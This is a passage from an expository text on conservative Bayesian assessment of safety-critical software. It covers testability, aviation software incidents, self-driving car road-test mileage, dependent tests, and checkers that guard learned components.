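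Zhao and colleagues defend something like the second row. They argue that no reasonable assessor would concentrate her belief at one tiny pfd, so they restrict her to Beta distributions, a standard family of smooth curves, and exclude those that rise steeply at the ends. They accept that a regulator might reject this restriction.

A regulator would have good reason to doubt the curve behind the second row. It gives a faulty system an even chance of a pfd worse than 1 in 1,000 and only a 0.07% chance of one better than 1 in a million. The demands can count as evidence of perfection because the curve nearly rules out tiny pfds. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the large systems described earlier, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years.

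The third row makes the exclusion explicit. It is the idea behind **testability**, the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. Jeffrey Voas and colleagues proposed it as a measure of how much successful tests are worth. If every fault would make the program fail at least once in 1,000 demands on average, a long clean run is good evidence that there are no faults. With a lower limit h on a faulty program's pfd, the probability of perfection after n successes is at least

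P / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − h)^n]

To raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 99%, the program must pass about 4.6/h tests. That is 4,600 tests if h is 1 in 1,000 and 4.6 million if it is 1 in a million. The engineer in the section on testing needed almost the same number to show, with 99% confidence, that the pfd was below h. Here the tests support the much stronger conclusion that the program will never fail, but only because she assumed in advance that no faulty program could have a pfd below h.

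Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that this is a strong assumption. A pfd that has zero probability before the tests has zero probability after them, so no evidence can correct a mistake about the limit. Strigini and Povyakalo add that assessors usually can't demonstrate such a limit, because they would have to show that something very unlikely, which nobody has observed, is impossible.

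The choice of limit can matter more than the prior probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini use a prior in which each tenfold range of pfds above the limit is equally likely. After a million successful tests, an assessor who started with a 10% probability of perfection and set the limit at 1 in a million reaches about 87%. One who started with 50% but set the limit at 1 in 100 trillion reaches about 64%.

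Making a program more testable may make it more dangerous. Bertolino and Strigini compare programs that are equally likely to be correct but have different lower limits on the pfd if they are faulty. The figures below follow from their prior if the prior probability of perfection is 10%, the program has passed 1,000 tests and its pfd must not exceed 1 in 10,000.

| Lower limit on a faulty program's pfd | Probability that the program is perfect | Probability that its pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 |
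|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trillion | 13% | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24% | 66% |

The more testable program is almost twice as likely to be perfect but much less likely to be good enough, because its faults, if it has any, cause failures more often. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that higher testability is sure to help developers only when it comes from better detection, such as extra checks on the program's internal values during tests. Writing the program so that faults cause failures more often can leave developers worse off.

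(Tests for perfection do have one practical advantage. They needn't copy the mix of demands in real use, so engineers can pick whatever tests are best at exposing faults.)

### What the aviation record shows

The record of airliner software is the main empirical reason to think that careful development can produce software without critical faults. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, summed up the record of DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines, as "no incidents due to flaws in software implementation". He distinguished the implementation of software requirements, which DO-178C covers, from the safety of those requirements, which other guidelines cover.

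Two Australian investigations from before 2015 show how hard it can be to draw that line. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply while climbing out of Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a software error had let the unit that measures the aircraft's motion use an accelerometer it had identified as faulty four years earlier. The tests were not required to cover that sequence of failures. It is hard to believe that anyone wanted the unit to use a sensor it had identified as faulty, though one could call this a gap in the requirements.

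The other case is clearer. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down without any command from the pilots, injuring at least 119 people. One unit had sent bursts of false data about the angle of the airflow, and the flight control computers' method for filtering out such bursts could not handle their timing. The method's design was at fault, so a program that implemented it exactly would have behaved the same way.

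In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the power on their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. Laboratory tests had shown that a counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all the main units had been started at the same time, they would shut down simultaneously and cut off the aircraft's alternating-current supply, even in flight. This looks like an ordinary programming mistake. It had caused no accident, so it does not contradict Rushby's statement, but it was a critical fault in software already in passenger service, and no flight had revealed it.

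Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. According to Indonesia's official investigation of the first crash, the contributing factors included reliance on one sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so the fault was in the requirements, and the crashes don't contradict what Rushby said about implementation.

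A less well-known fault on the same aircraft does count against it. Boeing's requirements called for every 737 MAX to show an alert when its two airflow sensors disagreed, but the display software showed the alert only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional indicator. Boeing admitted in 2019 that the software did not meet the requirements. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the first crash, because the alert could have helped the crew of an earlier flight and the mechanics identify the bad sensor.

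The programmers may have made a mistake, or somebody may have passed Boeing's requirement on to them wrongly. Either way, the fault falls within the scope of DO-178C, because, as Rushby explains, its reviews are supposed to confirm that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Boeing did not consider the alert necessary for safe flight, and it is far from certain that the alert would have prevented the crash. So it may still be true that an implementation fault has never *caused* an airliner to crash, but such faults have played a part in at least one incident.

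A later event is harder to classify. In November 2025, after an Airbus A320 pitched down unexpectedly, European regulators ordered urgent changes to thousands of aircraft in the A320 family. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, and most of the aircraft went back to an earlier version of the computer's software. Radiation is not a software fault, but software can be better or worse at detecting the data corruption it causes.

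The distinction between implementation and requirements gives an assessor only limited support for a probability of perfection. MCAS and the A330's filter would have been imperfect even if programmed flawlessly, because their requirements were wrong. The record does support the narrower claim that developers who follow the guidelines for the most critical software very rarely leave coding faults that cause accidents. This could help justify a small pnp for a component whose requirements are simple and have been checked by other means.

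Even for coding faults, we can't tell from the record whether failures are very rare or never happen. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2013 the A320 and its sister models had made about 80 million flights of a little under two hours each, or roughly 150 million hours, apparently without a critical failure of the flight control software. If that software had a fault that caused a critical failure once in a billion hours, the usual limit for aircraft, there would still be an 86% chance of no critical failures in that time. At ten times that failure rate, the chance would be 22%.

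An assessor who thought perfection and a rate of one failure in a billion hours equally likely would be only 54% confident of perfection after those 150 million hours. She would also have to allow for changes to the flight control software during that time. Zhao and colleagues note that an absence of accidents could mean either that software failures are extremely rare or that they happened and a second, differently designed computer kept them from causing accidents.

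According to the Australian investigators, the 2008 upset was the only known time that the A330's filter had caused such a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. Anyone who had examined the record a year earlier would have found many millions of hours without such a failure, even though the software had contained the fault all along.

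## What can be done when perfection is not believable?

After the 2008 dive, nobody could give the A330's filter any probability of perfection. There may never be grounds for giving a useful probability of perfection to large programs, or to programs that get their behaviour from machine learning. In such cases the assessor has to base her prior on some other belief, and how far ahead she can predict depends on which belief she can support.

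### Nearly perfect systems

The smallest change is to replace a pfd of zero with a tiny one. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest this for arguments based on a company's earlier products. If those products passed strict checks and then ran for years without failing, an assessor can reasonably believe that their pfds were zero or very close to it. For worst-case predictions, she can assign all of that belief to a single tiny pfd, q.

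Let P now be her probability that the new system's pfd is no worse than q. In the earlier formula for the chance of surviving the next m demands, P gains a factor of (1 − q)^(n+m) on the top and (1 − q)^n on the bottom. Taking these factors out leaves

worst case with near-perfection = worst case with perfection × (1 − q)^m

The table assumes that P is 0.9 and that the system has already passed 10,000 demands.

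| Demands still to come | Perfect | Pfd of at most 1 in 100 million | Pfd of at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| 1 million | 90.5% | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| 10 million | 90.1% | 81.5% | 0.004% |

Near-perfection is almost as good as perfection until the number of future demands reaches about 0.01/q. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens and eventually disappears.

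A reactor's protection system may face so few demands in its lifetime that testing can show it is reliable enough. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) supposes two demands a year for 50 years. A pfd of 1 in 10,000 gives the system a 99% chance of handling all 100, and engineers can test for that figure directly with about 46,000 simulated demands. For the same chance of no failures, an aircraft type that might make a billion flights would need a figure of 1 in 100 billion per flight, which no test could show.

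Near-perfection also works for a backup component. Let P_B be the probability that backup B is *not* nearly perfect. Then

pfd of the pair ≤ q × (1 − P_B) + pfd_A × P_B

The second term is the earlier bound for a backup that may be perfect. The first term is needed because a nearly perfect B can still fail, but on at most a fraction q of demands.

Zhao and colleagues compare the two bounds using beliefs loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment. They take A's pfd to be below 1 in 10,000 and q to be 1 in a million. After B passes 100,000 tests, both methods give the pair a pfd of about 1 in 13,000, with at least 85% confidence. After 10 million tests, the bound based on perfection is unchanged, but the one based on near-perfection improves to about 1 in a million.

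The assessor would hardly need the theorem for this result, because 10 million clean tests are enough on their own to give 99% confidence that B's pfd is below about 1 in 2 million, and the pair can't be worse than B. With shorter tests, the older bound is sometimes slightly better. Both bounds are conservative, so she can calculate both and use the lower one.

### At least as good as the old system

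When a new system replaces an old one, an assessor may have little idea of the new system's pfd but good reason to think it is no worse than the old one's. Regulators already reason this way. American rules allow some medical devices onto the market if they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

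Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, assign a probability, c, to the belief that the new system is at least as good as the old one. It is rarely 100%, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and a better component can still be wrong for the system around it. Suppose c is 90% and the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000. The new system's worst-case expected pfd is about 1 in 195 after it passes 10 tests, and about 1 in 960 after it passes 1,000. It can't fall below 1 in 1,000 however many tests the system passes, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that both systems have a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000.

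To get a lower figure, she has to say that the old system may be much better than 1 in 1,000. If she gives it a 50% chance of being perfect, adding the doubts gives the new one at least a 40% chance of being perfect, and 10,000 tests without a failure bring the bound down to about 1 in 27,000. If she can't believe in perfection, she needs a full probability distribution for the old system's pfd, which years of operating records might support.

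Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's curve as the prior for the new one can be optimistic, even if she is certain that the new system is no worse. The next table uses one of their curves, which has an average pfd of about 1 in 1,000. The middle column follows from Bayes' rule, and the last column is their worst case.

| Tests passed by the new system | Expected failures per million demands, with the old system's curve as the prior | Worst case, if the new system is certainly no worse |
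|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

The shortcut is harmless before any tests, but after a clean test it can give too much confidence in the new system, even if that system is certain to be no worse than the old one. The old system's curve includes some very bad pfds, which testing would soon expose. The new system might instead have a moderately bad pfd, such as 1 in 4,200, which is better but more likely to go undetected in 10,000 tests.

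The worst case is still useful for a reactor. At 138 failures per million demands, the chance of any failure in 100 demands is at most 1.4%. Without certainty that the new system is no worse, the bound again stops falling, at about 86 failures per million demands for this curve and a c of 90%.

### Road tests of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars depend on machine learning, and some have already crashed, so a claim that the whole car is perfect is not believable. The RAND Corporation studied how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans have about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the classical formula in the section on testing, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that their rate is that low.

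Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how much driving prior knowledge could save. Their assessor makes two statements before the road tests:

- She has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The goal might be 100 times better than human drivers.
- She is certain that the rate is no lower than some floor, such as 1 in 10^15 per mile. Tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

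She wants confidence c that the rate is below p, here the human rate. If nobody dies in the tests, the worst prior puts θ exactly on the goal and the rest of her belief just above p. Bayes' rule then gives the distance needed:

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

The table applies their theorem with the goal and floor above.

| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Miles for 95% confidence, no deaths | Miles for 95% confidence, one death |
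|---|---|---|
| Classical formula, no prior | 275 million | 435 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs almost as much driving as RAND's figure. If she starts out 90% sure, she needs only a quarter as much, but she must have that confidence before the driving begins. Zhao and colleagues would base it mainly on separate safety subsystems that do something simple, such as bringing the car to a stop. If these don't use machine learning, engineers can verify them by established methods and look at how often similar verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

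With one death, the worst prior moves her belief in a good car from the goal down to the floor. A death would be almost impossible there, so it counts heavily against the car being good. The distance she needs therefore depends strongly on the floor. Raising the floor to 1 in a trillion cuts the distance in the bottom row to about 920 million miles.

By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, so driving 69 million was feasible. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all the miles must come from the same version of the software. An assessor can still use some evidence from before an update if she can justify a belief that links the two versions, much like the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one.

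Developers also publish figures on disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's figures. The 2020 study recommends using forecasts from such models to plan tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

Even a successful road test supports only a claim about the death rate. At the rate for human drivers, a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cause about 109 deaths a year. Under the classical formula, verifying a stricter target of one death in 10 billion miles requires about 30 billion test miles, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

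### Recovering from a failure

A single failure weakens an argument from perfection even more, reducing its guarantee to zero. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show what an assessor must believe beforehand for confidence to recover. They solve the worst-case problem for any number of failures and any number of pfd ranges, given the assessor's probability for each range.

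Two ranges aren't enough. Suppose an assessor states only how likely the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to be above or below 1 in 10,000. After a failure, the worst prior consistent with this puts all her belief in the lower range on a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. It puts the rest on a pfd close to 1, and no number of later successes will help.

The assessor needs a third range for systems that are very good but not perfect, such as those with a pfd between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. She can still believe in that range after the failure. As successes accumulate, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next m demands can then rise towards (1 − 1/10,000)^m. This limit is 99.5% for 46 demands, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000, so after a failure the method is useful only for short predictions.

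Salako and Muhammad also revisit Littlewood and Wright's rule for testing after a repair, which used a uniform prior. They keep the probabilities that prior gives to those three ranges, but assume the worst about where the pfd lies within each.

| Failures so far | Total demands for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
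| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

When there are no failures, the smooth shape of the uniform prior accounts for a tenfold difference, although perhaps no assessor has defended that shape. The uniform prior gives only a 0.01% chance to a pfd below 1 in 10,000, so the last column is not a target for real systems. An assessor with any real confidence in the system would need fewer tests.

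### When tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the result of one test doesn't affect the next. That is doubtful for cars, which drive mile after mile in the same weather on the same roads. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor include her doubt about this assumption in the prior.

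Their model describes a system by its pfd, x, and by λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The chance of passing n tests is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1)

When λ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the chance is 1 − x for any n. Every test then has the same result as the first, so a million successes provide no more evidence than one.

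The next table applies their theorem to an assessor who starts out 63% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. In the last column, she also sees a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, meaning they cluster.

| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
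| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1 million | Practically 100% | 17% |

Her confidence rises, peaks at about 83%, and then falls towards zero even though the system never fails. A system with a pfd of 1 in 20,000 satisfies the claim, but it would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. A worse system would probably pass them all if every test gave the same result as the first test. So a longer run without failures makes it look more likely that something is wrong with the tests.

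The earlier example of the oracle that approves everything shows the same effect. Salako and Zhao have in mind causes such as a faulty oracle or a set of tests that are each too easy. Engineers should therefore use the calculation to decide when to stop adding tests and start checking them, for instance by confirming that the system resets between demands. Up to about 10,000 tests, the doubt lowers this assessor's confidence by only seven percentage points.

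Belief in perfection would help here too, because a perfect system passes every test whether or not the tests are independent. If she gave perfection a 10% probability, her worst-case confidence would level off at about 67% instead of falling to zero. Doubt about *negative* correlation, where a failure makes the next failure less likely, has no visible effect on the results.

### Systems with learned components

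Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to assure it for a critical job. They would trust it as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that engineers build and verify by conventional methods, so that the safety claim depends mainly on those components.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a self-driving car. A learned channel proposes how to drive, a checker approves or rejects each proposal, and a fallback brings the car to a low-risk state after a rejection. If the checker is simple enough to be possibly perfect, the bound for monitors applies. For example, with a pnp of 1 in 100, the checker lets through on average at most 1 in 100 of the learned channel's dangerous proposals, provided that the fallback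 works and the checker and learned channel don't share a faulty sensor.

A guard is the most promising option for long operation, because it restores a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the distance travelled grows. It works best where it can rely on simple measurements, such as the position of a truck in a closed mine. On a public road, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, the guard may itself need machine learning to recognise other vehicles. If it does, the assessor has no good grounds for calling it perfect and must judge it by its record.

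That record is hard to interpret. If the checker makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it. They also need to know whether each mistake was a missed danger or a false alarm, but many logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious attempts to use such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

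Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A checker that decides ten times a second would make that many decisions, and at this rate about four errors, in under an hour and a half. Consecutive decisions are also nearly identical, so the log contains far fewer than 50,000 independent tests. For a learned checker, then, the record can support a claim of a modest error rate over a short period in familiar conditions, but not a claim about a fleet's lifetime.
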